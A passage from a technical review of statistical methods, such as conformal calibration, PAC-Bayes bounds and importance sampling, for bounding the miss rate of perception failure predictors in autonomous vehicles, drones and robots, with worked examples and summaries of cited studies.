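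Engineers normally need fresh data to validate a threshold they chose after seeing the failures. With conformal calibration they don't need fresh data, because they fix the score and k in advance and the ranking argument already accounts for how the threshold is chosen. If they try several scores on the same failures and keep the one with the fewest false alarms, they generally lose the guarantee.

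The lowest miss rate that M calibration failures can support is 1/(M + 1). The earlier budget of 1 unsafe run in 10,000, with faults in 1% of runs, allowed a miss rate of 1%, or 0.5% with half the budget reserved for the fallback. These limits require at least 99 and 199 calibration failures, which would take roughly 10,000 and 20,000 ordinary runs to collect.

### From rankings to warning systems

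In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues applied the ranking argument to warning systems. Their system uses a simulator's forecast to score how safe the next few seconds will be, with lower scores meaning more danger. Engineers collect past cases that turned out to be unsafe and record the score each was given beforehand. For each new situation, the system calculates the share of these unsafe cases that scored lower. It issues a warning unless that share is very high.

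For a chosen tolerance ε and a set A of unsafe cases, Luo and colleagues prove that

miss rate ≤ ε + 1/(|A| + 1),

where |A| is the number of cases. The second term covers rounding, because the ranking moves in steps of 1/(|A| + 1). This makes the bound slightly cautious. It requires at least 20 unsafe cases for a useful system with a 5% miss rate, although the direct argument needs only 19. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough in practice to keep false alarms low.

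The researchers tested the method on recordings of real driving. The system had to use an existing program's trajectory forecasts to warn a driver when another road user was about to come too close. Trajectories from the same scene are related, so they drew only one from each scene. With 50 to 70 unsafe cases from the nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, the average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the bound. The false alarm rate was well below 1%.

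The score was less informative in a second test, where a network estimated whether a robot gripper would pick up an object. With a 5% tolerance, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% tolerance, the figures were 10% and 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A random score is unrelated to whether a grasp fails, so catching 95% of the failures requires raising an alarm on 95% of all grasps.

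Having too few unsafe cases causes the same problem even when the score is good. Luo and colleagues prove that a system that uses only the ranking of scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε from T unsafe cases must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% miss rate, that minimum is 50%. Nine cases divide the ranking into steps of 10%, so the system can guarantee 5% only by adding alarms at random half the time.

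Only the unsafe cases enter the calculation, so the bound does not depend on how common they are. Engineers can collect more failures than would occur in ordinary use, provided they keep the same mix of failure types. The taxi example with clear and rainy weather showed how much a different mix can change the miss rate.

### A full guarantee for the closed loop

Sinha and colleagues combined this method with a controller that always keeps a fallback available. Their Fallback-Safe MPC is a form of model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

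The design starts with an error set, which is the perception contract. In the taxiing example, it contains all errors of up to 1.3 meters in position and 7 degrees in heading. The engineers also define a recovery set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely without the suspect perception. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway, which requires measuring only its speed.

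At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan, which must start with the same action. The fallback plan must stay safe and reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every disturbance within known limits and every estimation error in the error set. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the vehicle has already taken the first action of this fallback plan and can continue with the rest.

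Under the first theorem, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run if no perception fault occurs before the step at which the alarm sounds, so an alarm at the same step as the first fault is still in time. This result reduces the fallback and residual terms in the general safety inequality to zero. It assumes that disturbances stay within their limits, that the fallback uses accurate measurements, and that a fallback plan exists at the start.

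A simulation of a drone crossing a road shows why the controller must prepare the fallback in advance. The fallback was to land on either side of the road. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone before the road until it found a plan that would reach the far side. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, and had to land the drone on the road. Both controllers had a perfect failure predictor, so the simulation tested only the planning.

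### One score from each run

Because neighboring images in a run are related, Sinha and colleagues use only one score from each calibration run that contains a fault, taken at the step of the first fault. If the runs are independent, so are these scores.

To apply the ranking argument to a new run, imagine that the run continues until its first fault, whatever alarms sound before then. The predictor misses the fault only if it is silent at every step up to and including that one. The probability of this is no higher than the probability that it is silent at the step of the first fault, which the ranking argument bounds. The result is

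P(no alarm by the first fault, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV.

Here δ is the chosen tolerance and |A| is the number of calibration runs with a fault. TV is the total variation distance between the first faults in calibration and those in service. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, and it is zero if the distributions are the same. (A sentence after the formula in the paper mistakenly gives the first two terms as the probability of a timely warning. They bound the probability of a miss.)

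Sinha and colleagues conclude that the shift term is zero if engineers collect the calibration runs in the same mix of environments, using the same controller, and a supervisor with access to the true state triggers the fallback exactly when the first fault occurs. This step of the proof has a gap because it compares the calibration faults with faults in runs where no earlier alarm has sounded, and such runs may have unusually low scores even when nothing else has changed. The argument with the imagined run gives the same final guarantee without that comparison.

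The second theorem combines the miss bound with the safety of the controller:

P(the whole run is safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV.

With 39 faulty calibration runs, δ = 2.5% and no shift, the second and third terms are 2.5% each, so at least 95% of runs will be safe on average.

### The runway test

Sinha and colleagues trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested the whole system in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. The score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained on images from the same clear mornings, so a large reconstruction error suggested an unfamiliar image.

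Every run began in clear weather. In one third of the runs, on average, visibility began to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow. The aircraft had to stay within 6 meters of the center line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs to calibrate the threshold and another 900 to test it.

The measured miss rate was below the bound at every tolerance tested. False alarms were close to zero for miss-rate bounds as low as 5%. In a test with a guaranteed failure probability of at most 10%, no aircraft left the runway. The researchers also simulated the runs where the fallback took over as if it had not, and the aircraft failed in over 80% of them.

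With bad weather in about a third of the runs, the calibration set probably contained about 33 faults or fewer. That is enough for a bound of 5%, but not for one much below 3%. The 900 test runs can support a much stronger claim about the same simulated conditions. If none of the 900 left the runway, the exact binomial method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.33% on the probability of leaving it. The calibration theorem is most useful before such a large test has been run. The experiment drew the calibration and test runs from the same mix of weather, so it did not test the shift term.

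### Counting how rare faults are

The end-to-end theorem gives the same bound whether faults occur in every run or in one run in a thousand. The probability of an undetected failure is the miss rate times the fault rate, but the proof replaces the fault rate with 1. If faults occur in 1% of runs and the miss-rate bound is 5%, the theorem bounds the share of unsafe runs at 5%, while multiplying the two gives a bound of 0.05%.

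This makes the theorem far too weak for demanding targets, but the theorem also remains valid if faults become more common, as long as the new faults resemble the old ones. Guaranteeing at most 1 unsafe run in 10,000 would require at least 10,000 calibration failures, while an engineer who could rely on a fault rate of 1% would need only about 100.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, keep the fault rate in the bound. For a miss rate of at most ε and a failure rate β, they state

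P(failure without a warning) ≤ ε × β.

The paper suggests estimating β from the share of recorded runs that failed, or using a more cautious bound, which a safety argument needs.

In Feldman and colleagues' method, a person watches simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe. The system stores the state at which each one stopped. During operation, it raises an alarm when the current state comes within a certain distance of a stored failure. To set this distance, it measures how far each stored failure is from the nearest other one, then takes a value near the high end of these measurements. They prove that the same failures can be used both to build this detector and to calibrate it.

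Reusing failures matters when there are few. With 25 failures, the method can guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. Standard machine-learning classifiers, calibrated for comparison, needed 15 of the failures for training. That left 10 for calibration, so the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1/11, or 9.1%.

The experiment used a simulated drone that flew through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers labeled 45 of 200 flights as unsafe. Each of 20 random splits used 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights to build the detector and the rest to test it. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit for every image representation tested.

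The guarantee counts an alarm at the moment when the person would have stopped the flight. If that person waits until a crash is unavoidable, the alarm may come too late for the fallback to work. Labelers must stop flights early, or engineers must mark an earlier state as the failure.

An early alarm does not guarantee a safe outcome. In another simulation, a drone collided with obstacles in 52% of flights. With ε = 10%, the bound on collisions without a warning was 5.2% of flights. With a backup controller that steered toward earlier safe flights, the drone collided in 14% of 50 flights. The warning bound does not cover flights in which the backup controller takes over and fails.

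### What an average over calibration sets hides

The miss-rate bounds of Luo, Sinha and Feldman are averages over both new faults and the sets of calibration failures that engineers might have collected. A developer normally collects one set, calculates one threshold from it and installs that threshold in every vehicle. The resulting predictor's miss rate can be much higher than the average.

In the example with 19 calibration failures, suppose the threshold happens to lie so high that 10% of all possible faults score below it. This can occur only if none of the 19 failures came from the lowest-scoring 10%. The probability that they all missed that region is

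0.9¹⁹ = 13.5%.

This is also the probability that the miss rate exceeds 10%, so about one calibration set in seven gives a predictor that misses faults at more than twice the 5% average rate. The average is still 5% because other sets produce lower thresholds and lower miss rates.

When the failures are independent and no two have the same score, the miss rate of the resulting predictor follows a beta distribution with parameters k and M + 1 − k. The table uses this distribution to compare four calibration sets, each of which gives an average miss rate of 5%.

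| Calibration failures | Threshold at | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 19 | lowest score | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| 99 | 5th lowest | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| 199 | 10th lowest | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The driving experiments by Luo and colleagues show a similar spread. On the second dataset, from Lyft, the miss rate at a 6% tolerance had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points across random splits, more than half the tolerance, although they describe the variation as small and report it as a variance of 0.0014. At a 2% tolerance, the standard deviation was 3.1 points. Some of this variation comes from the small number of failures in each test set.

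An average can still be the right number for some decisions. Before anyone has collected the calibration failures, the probability that the next fault will go undetected is 5%, which already allows for bad luck in calibration. Once the threshold is set, though, an unlucky one affects every vehicle in a fleet. Luo and colleagues add that an individual driver will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but a company with a large fleet also has to consider whether many warnings could fail together.

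Engineers can use the beta distribution directly to get a guarantee for one predictor. If they set the threshold at the lowest of 59 independent failure scores, the probability that the miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This requires about three times as many failures as the average guarantee. It also lowers the average miss rate to 1.7%, but usually causes more false alarms.

Luo and colleagues argue that the number of failures needed for the stronger guarantee must grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which would mean about 600 failures for a 5% limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose when the miss rate is close to zero. The exact calculation needs only 59 failures, but they must be independent, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

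### Learning the predictor and bounding its errors together

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, use a different theory, PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the training set, so it explicitly allows for the chance of an unlucky training set. The method also covers the training of the predictor, whereas ordinary conformal calibration starts with a finished score.

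Farid and colleagues predict failures of the whole task, such as a collision or a dropped object, rather than perception faults. Each training environment produces one run, and the prediction for that run is either right or wrong. The runs can therefore be independent even though the images within each run are not.

The method trains a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network instead of a single set of weights. It starts from a distribution chosen without the final training data, called the prior, and adjusts it to obtain the posterior. For N training environments, with probability at least 1 − δ,

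true error ≤ training error + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) ].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, so a predictor that moves further to fit its training data receives a larger penalty. Farid and colleagues train the network to minimize the entire right-hand side and use separate data to obtain a good prior.

The error in this formula includes both missed failures and false alarms, so the bound also limits the joint probability that a run fails and the predictor raises no alarm. But the penalty is substantial, at 2.2 percentage points for N = 10,000 environments and δ = 1%, even if the posterior equals the prior. Reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take nearly 800 million environments with this form of the bound.

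### Why an accurate predictor may never warn

Minimizing total error can produce a useless predictor when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails when the sum of two random numbers, each between −1 and 1, is at least 1. The predictor sees only the first number. Failures occur 12.5% of the time, but failure is never more likely than success given the first number. Even when the first number is 1, the second is negative half the time. The most accurate predictor therefore never warns, so it is right 87.5% of the time but misses every failure.

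The invented taxi test has the same problem. Its predictor missed 10 faults and raised 495 false alarms, so it was wrong in 505 of 10,000 runs. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong only in the 100 runs with a fault. Its total error would be about five times lower, but its joint probability of fault and silence would be ten times higher.

Farid and colleagues therefore replace total error with a weighted sum:

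(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate.

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. Each rate is calculated only over its own kind of run, failed or successful, so the successes no longer mask rare failures. Setting λ = 0 gives a bound on the miss rate alone.

This class-conditional bound is looser when failures are rare. For the miss rate, it multiplies the square-root penalty by at least one over the share of runs that fail, and adds a term that also grows as failures become rarer. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the 2.2-point penalty becomes more than 220 points, so the bound is useless. If conformal calibration had a score built without those 100 failures, it could use them to guarantee an average miss rate of 1%, or a miss rate below 3% at 95% confidence.

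### The drone and the robot arm

In the main experiment, a drone used depth images to choose a path between obstacles. It needed about half a second to stop, so the predictor had to warn 10 images before a collision. Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and used another 10,000 for the posterior and the bound. In a harder version, they added obstacles hidden behind other obstacles.

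| | Standard obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drone fails without a predictor, simulated | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Proved bound on prediction errors | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Prediction errors, simulated | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Prediction errors, 15 real flights each | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The bounds are close to the simulated error rates, but they allow many missed failures. If every error allowed in the standard setting were a miss, the miss rate could be as high as 12.8 / 25.3, or about 51%. The separate class-conditional bounds address this, and Farid and colleagues found that these bounds were also close to the simulated rates.

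In the real flights, the predictor missed no failures. Whenever it stopped the drone, the researchers repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. They found 2 real failures in the standard setting and 9 with hidden obstacles. With no misses in 11 failures, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%, assuming that both settings have the same miss rate. These flights therefore cannot support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the predictor catches 90% of failures.

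The second experiment used a robot arm that picked up mugs. Farid and colleagues tested three versions of its control network, which failed about 12%, 22% and 48% of the time in simulation. They proved bounds on total prediction error of 8.7%, 13.0% and 14.2%, and the errors in simulation were 5.8%, 10.1% and 11.8%.

On the real arm, the predictor for the most reliable version was wrong in 2 of 30 trials, both false alarms. For the middle version, it was wrong in 4 of 30, or 13.3%, slightly above the bound. Thirty trials are too few for this to contradict the theory, and the bound applies to simulated environments, whose images may differ from those of a real camera. Across both sets of trials, the predictor missed 1 of 11 failures, which gives a 95% upper bound of 36% on the miss rate. The miss rate for the least reliable version is unclear because its printed outcome counts add up to only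 20 of 30 trials.

### Choosing between the guarantees

Farid and colleagues criticize conformal prediction because many individual predictors can exceed the stated miss-rate limit. In their two-number example, the average miss rate met the 5% target, but many of the calibrated predictors exceeded it. This criticism applies to the average guarantee but not to a threshold chosen with the beta distribution, which also limits the probability that the calibration set produces a predictor exceeding the limit.

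The PAC-Bayes bound also applies to an average, the expected error rate of a neural network drawn at random from the posterior. For the drone flights, the researchers selected one network in each setting, and its error rate could differ from that average.

If a team already has a reasonable score and an independent set of failures, conformal calibration with the beta distribution is usually the better choice for a safety argument. It needs far fewer failures and directly bounds the miss rate of the predictor the team will install. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the team has thousands of environments with frequent failures and wants to use the same data to train a predictor and bound both kinds of error. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that controllers with success rates such as 99.9% may require very many samples.

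### Detectors calibrated only on successful runs

Many recent methods use no failure data. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that robots can fail in too many ways for developers to record them all. Even in the simple task of placing a square on a peg, a single controller dropped the square early or late, tilted it in different directions, or never picked it up. Their detector learns what successful runs look like and raises an alarm when a run deviates too far.

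The threshold also comes from successful runs. If engineers take the highest score from each of 19 successes and set the threshold at the highest of these 19 values, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This is the same ranking argument applied to successes, so it limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. A random score calibrated this way would raise false alarms on 5% of successful runs and could miss 95% of failures.

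Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used a small set of successful runs to calibrate a failure detector for surgical robots. The detector compares camera observations with a learned model's predictions based on the robot's recent movements. With the robot's wrist camera, it detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs. Averaged over four repetitions of the training, the figures were 93.4% and 4.7%.

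The theorem covers false alarms but not the detection rate, which the researchers measured on 20 kinds of failure they chose. They induced 230 of the 320 failures, for example by blurring the image or forcing the gripper open. A different mix of failures could give a different detection rate. The alarms also came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, which may be too late for some fallbacks.

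Other methods have the same limitation. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves a bound on the probability of wrongly flagging a successful run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of the highest scores in the calibration runs and reports a measured detection rate. In *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), even the false-alarm level is approximate, because the method omits the small correction that an exact guarantee requires for a finite number of runs.

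Engineers can bound the miss rate of a predictor trained on successes by keeping its score and recalibrating the threshold on a separate set of failures, since the ranking argument works with any score. In the runway test, Sinha and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on data from clear mornings, then set the threshold using recorded perception faults.

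## Getting enough failures to test on when failures are rare

Engineers need perception faults to calibrate a predictor and measure its miss rate, but a good perception system produces few of them. Engineers can search old recordings for faults, stage difficult conditions, inject faults or simulate them. These methods are faster than waiting for faults to occur, but the measured miss rate holds in operation only if the collected faults match operational faults in kind and proportion.

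### What each method preserves and distorts

When runs are drawn from the operational distribution, the faults that occur naturally in them have the same mix as in operation, apart from chance variation. But runs collected over a dry summer contain no snow, and waiting for faults on a real vehicle can be dangerous. *MarMot* (2023), which compares failure predictors on a small physical rover, notes that collecting network faults with a real car would take extensive resources and could raise ethical problems.

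Searching recordings preserves the real camera, roads and weather, but the search method determines which faults turn up. Suppose engineers in the invented taxi test review only the 585 runs with an alarm. They find all 90 caught faults and none of the 10 missed ones, so they calculate a miss rate of zero. They can remove this bias by also reviewing a random tenth of the 9,415 silent runs and counting each fault there ten times. On average, though, this finds only one of the 10 missed faults, so the estimate is very uncertain. Dong and colleagues point to a more refined sampling method that uses clues about which inputs a network is likely to misclassify and still gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

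Recordings also do not change in response to what the system under test does. Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment in which closed-loop simulation revealed several safety violations that offline tests had missed.

A team can stage difficult conditions with the real sensors and vehicle, for example by driving toward a low sun or spraying water on the lens. The team chooses how often each condition occurs and how severe it is. *CheckVLA* (2026), which tests a failure predictor for mobile robots, points out that severe disturbances can be easier to detect but harder to recover from. A team that stages only heavy blur may therefore overestimate how often the predictor catches light blur.

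Engineers can inject a fault into the camera image, the perception output or the network itself. They then know exactly when the fault began and can repeat the run without it. However, where they inject the fault can determine whether a predictor catches it. If they add 3 meters to the position estimate without changing the image, a predictor that looks for unusual images has nothing to detect. A predictor that looks for sudden jumps catches the fault easily, although a real 3-meter error might build up slowly.

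A simulator provides the true state at every step and can safely repeat a crash, but its images and physics are only approximations. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of this problem in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They warn that a simulator more benign than reality hides failures, while flaws in the simulation can produce failures that never occur on the road. A failure predictor can also look better in simulation than it is. If it flags unfamiliar images, it may raise an alarm only because an image is computer-generated, and so appear to catch faults that it would miss with a real camera.

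### Glare and blur

Suppose engineers stage 500 perception faults with glare and 500 with motion blur. The predictor misses 5 of the glare faults (1%) and 150 of the blur faults (30%). The pooled miss rate is 155 out of 1,000, or 15.5%.

This figure depends on the decision to stage equal numbers. If blur causes a tenth of the faults in operation, the miss rate there is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

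If blur causes nine tenths, it is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.1%.

Staging 50,000 faults of each kind would only make the 15.5% figure more precise. Conformal calibration on the pooled faults has the same weakness. A threshold that misses 5% of the pool might miss 10% of the blur faults and none of the glare faults. If 90% of the faults in operation came from blur, the miss rate there would be 9%.

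One fix is to reweight the miss rates by how often each kind of fault occurs in operation. The weights must be shares of faults, not shares of driving time, as the earlier rain example showed. Measuring these weights requires natural faults, but far fewer than measuring each miss rate would.

The weights are uncertain too. Suppose the team has 20 natural faults, of which 2 involve blur. The estimated miss rate is again 3.9%, but a 95% upper bound has to allow for chance in the blur share and both miss rates. If each of these three bounds has a 1.67% chance of being wrong, the upper bounds are 34% for the blur share, 34.6% for the blur miss rate and 2.5% for the glare miss rate. Together they give an upper bound of about 13% on the overall miss rate. Most of the increase comes from the small number of natural faults, so staging more blur would barely help.

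The other repair is to claim only the miss rate of the worst kind, which is 30% here, or about 34% with an allowance for chance. This bound holds for any mixture of glare and blur, so the team doesn't need to know how often each occurs in operation. But the bound can be very cautious, and it covers only changes in the mixture of kinds, not changes within a kind. If heavy and light blur have different miss rates, the 30% still depends on how much of each the team staged, and the team would have to treat them as separate kinds and test both.

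### Kinds of fault that nobody listed

Both repairs assume that every fault in operation is either glare or blur. A frozen video feed is neither, and the tests provide no evidence that the predictor would catch it. A cautious argument must therefore count every unlisted fault as missed. If u is the share of operational faults that are not on the list, then

miss rate ≤ u + (1 − u) × miss rate on listed kinds.

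With u = 5%, the reweighted miss rate rises from 3.9% to 8.7%, and the worst-kind rate rises from 30% to 33.5%. Even if a predictor caught every listed fault, we could not claim a miss rate below 5%.

Only natural faults can bound u, the share of faults missing from the list. The team must finalize the list before checking new faults against it, since a list written afterward can always be made to fit. If 59 new faults in a row are all on the list, the binomial bound puts u below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that u is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 in a row.

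If faults occur in 1% of runs, collecting 299 takes about 30,000 runs. The same number of runs without a missed fault would directly show a joint probability below 1 in 10,000. Collecting listed faults artificially therefore does not remove the need for extensive natural testing when the safety target is this strict. But it does let the team redesign the predictor without repeating the natural runs, because the share of unlisted faults depends on the perception network and not on the predictor.

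### Importance sampling

When faults come from a simulator, engineers can make difficult conditions more common and correct for this exactly. Let x describe everything the simulator draws at random in a run, such as weather, starting position and image noise. Let p(x) be the probability density of x in operation, and let f(x) be 1 if the run contains a missed fault and 0 otherwise. The joint probability μ is then the average of f(x) when x is drawn from p.

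Plain (Monte Carlo) simulation draws n runs from p and calculates the share in which f = 1. This is very slow for rare failures. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) states that estimating a probability of 1 in a million to within a relative error of 1% takes 10 billion simulations.

Importance sampling draws the runs from another density, q, that produces more failures. It then weights each run by p/q:

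estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

A run that is five times as likely in the simulation as in operation counts one fifth. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every kind of run in which a missed fault is possible. Its variance is

(1/n) × ( E[f(X) × p(X)/q(X)] − μ² ),

where the average E is over operational runs. With q = p, this becomes the usual μ(1 − μ)/n. The variance is small when failing runs have small weights, and it can become enormous if q makes some failures rarer than they are in operation.

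In the earlier rain example, 10% of runs took place in rain, and the joint probability was 0.46%. With 10,000 plain simulations, the standard error of the estimate is 0.068 percentage points. If engineers simulate rain in half the runs instead, each rainy run has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each clear run has 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The standard error then falls to 0.031 percentage points. Plain simulation would need almost five times as many runs to match that.

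The best possible q would generate only failing runs, in the same proportions as they occur in operation. Every run would then have the weight μ, and the variance would be zero. But building this q requires knowing μ, so practical methods approximate it by learning from the failures they find.

### Missing a whole region of failures

Learning from known failures can hide others. Suppose scene brightness is normally distributed, and the system has an undetected failure when a scene is at least 4 standard deviations brighter than average or at least 3 darker. The probability is 0.003% for bright failures and 0.135% for dark ones. A team finds a bright failure first and centers q on scenes 4 standard deviations brighter than average.

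In 10,000 simulations, the chance of drawing even one dark failure is about 1 in 80 million. The team will almost certainly report a failure probability of 0.003%, with a standard error of about 2% of that value, when the true probability is about 44 times higher. The standard error doesn't reflect the missed failures because the team calculates it only from the runs it drew, which almost certainly include no dark failures.

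Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As failures become rarer, an estimate made with a q aimed at only one of two failure regions can settle far below the true failure probability while its measured error still looks acceptable.

Their first remedy is to find the most likely failure in each region and center part of q on it. This works only if the search has found every region. Their second is to estimate an upper bound, using a classifier that draws a boundary around all the failures. The bound is guaranteed only if making an input more extreme never turns a failure into a success. The brightness example violates this condition, because brightening a dark scene removes the failure, and perception networks may often violate it too.

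More recent methods address parts of the problem. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) develops an adaptive method for systems with several separate failure regions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of samples.

A simpler safeguard is to draw some runs from the operational distribution. If 1,000 of the 10,000 brightness simulations are drawn this way, they will contain 1.35 dark failures on average, with a 26% chance of containing none. These runs protect against a failure region that nobody suspects only as well as a plain test of 1,000 runs would.

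### Rare failure estimates for perception systems

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) estimated how often a neural network fails to detect a runway during a landing approach. They generated images in a flight simulator, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The operational distribution was centered on the usual angle of 3 degrees and gave more weight to short distances.

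Their method builds a statistical map of where the detector fails and uses it to choose the next image to test. It divides its choices between poorly explored areas, the edges of known failure regions, and likely failures. Of the 999 images tested, 571 were failures. The researchers then combined the map with the operational distribution and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. Sampling 999 images directly from that distribution would have found only about six failures.

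Exploration mattered in a separate test on an artificial problem with two failure regions and a known answer. With 90 samples, a search that only refined the edges of known regions had a relative error of 94%. Combining all three kinds of choice reduced the error to 3.6%.

The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, and Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends heavily on the assumed operational distribution. That distribution does not vary the weather or the time of day. The estimate also covers only single images, with no closed loop or failure predictor, so it is an estimate of the fault rate and not the joint probability.

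Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a closed loop in which their car followed another at 70 km/h and had to brake when the car in front stopped. They used a perception error model instead of rendering images. The model gives the probability that a real detector would see a vehicle, given the vehicle's position, type and amount of occlusion. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 objects in real photographs. Over ten rounds, their method learned to make the simulated detector fail mainly at distances where failing to brake would cause a crash.

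| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | not available |
| Every detection has a 50% chance | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Every detection has a 50% chance | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned from earlier rounds | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The method with a fixed 50% chance produced the most crashes, but through sequences of errors that would almost never occur in operation. Its first estimate was more than 30 orders of magnitude below the learned method's but had a smaller relative standard error. Neither the number of failures nor the standard error is enough to judge such an estimate.

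Even the learned estimate of 5 in a quadrillion is not a credible crash rate for a real car, because the model draws each detection independently once it has set the positions of the vehicles. It therefore leaves out the persistent misses described earlier. To illustrate how rare crashes can be, Innes and Ramamoorthy describe a detector that misses 1% of images and causes a crash only if it misses 20 in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ if the misses are independent. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740. Importance sampling is an efficient way to calculate the consequences of an error model, but it doesn't correct the model itself. The researchers also acknowledge that the model omits weather and time of day, and assume that its probabilities are accurate.

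*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) applied importance sampling to a traffic-sign classifier and needed over 600 times fewer samples than plain simulation. The paper tested the classifier on its own, without a predictor.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system by injecting errors into its estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. 2,000 plain simulations produced no collisions. A reinforcement learning search caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but these tended to follow one pattern. A search that learned a distribution of dangerous errors caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but the errors were more varied and more probable.

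These percentages measure how successful the search was, not how safe the truck is, and Warner and colleagues do not estimate a collision probability. They also did not measure the real sensor errors. They assumed a normal distribution, which they treat as an upper limit on what the specification allows. A sensor that meets the specification should therefore be at least as safe as the assumed one, but the limit does not cover how long an error lasts.

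None of these four studies included a perception failure predictor in the simulated system. To add one to Innes and Ramamoorthy's method, engineers would have to train the error model on paired records of whether the detector saw each object and whether the predictor raised an alarm. They would also have to direct the search towards runs in which perception fails and the predictor raises no alarm. A search for perception faults alone might concentrate on obvious ones that the predictor always catches, and never find the undetected failures that the safety argument has to bound.

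### When injected faults are unlike real ones

Importance sampling can correct the frequency of simulated faults only if the simulator can produce the kinds of faults that really occur. Popov and Strigini warned that, for inserted programming errors, the chance that a checker misses an injected fault "may be totally unrelated" to the chance that it misses a real one.

They argue that choosing common kinds of fault does not solve this, because common faults are not necessarily representative of those that will occur in operation. They still consider injection useful for finding weaknesses in a checker, and they accept that a measured coverage can be valid in operation if there is a specific argument for it. They ask researchers to support such arguments by comparing predictions from injected faults with measurements in real operation.

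Evidence on faults in the networks themselves is not encouraging. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) checked whether a standard tool could reproduce the programming and training mistakes collected in several benchmarks. The tool fully reproduced only 20% of them, or 43% excluding two benchmarks largely outside its scope. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) calls the resemblance between artificial and real faults an open question.

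The evidence is mixed for bad weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took networks that label every pixel of a street scene and compared each network's accuracy on artificially altered images with its accuracy on photographs of real fog, rain, snow and darkness. A correlation of 1 would mean the two accuracies follow a straight line across the networks.

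| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
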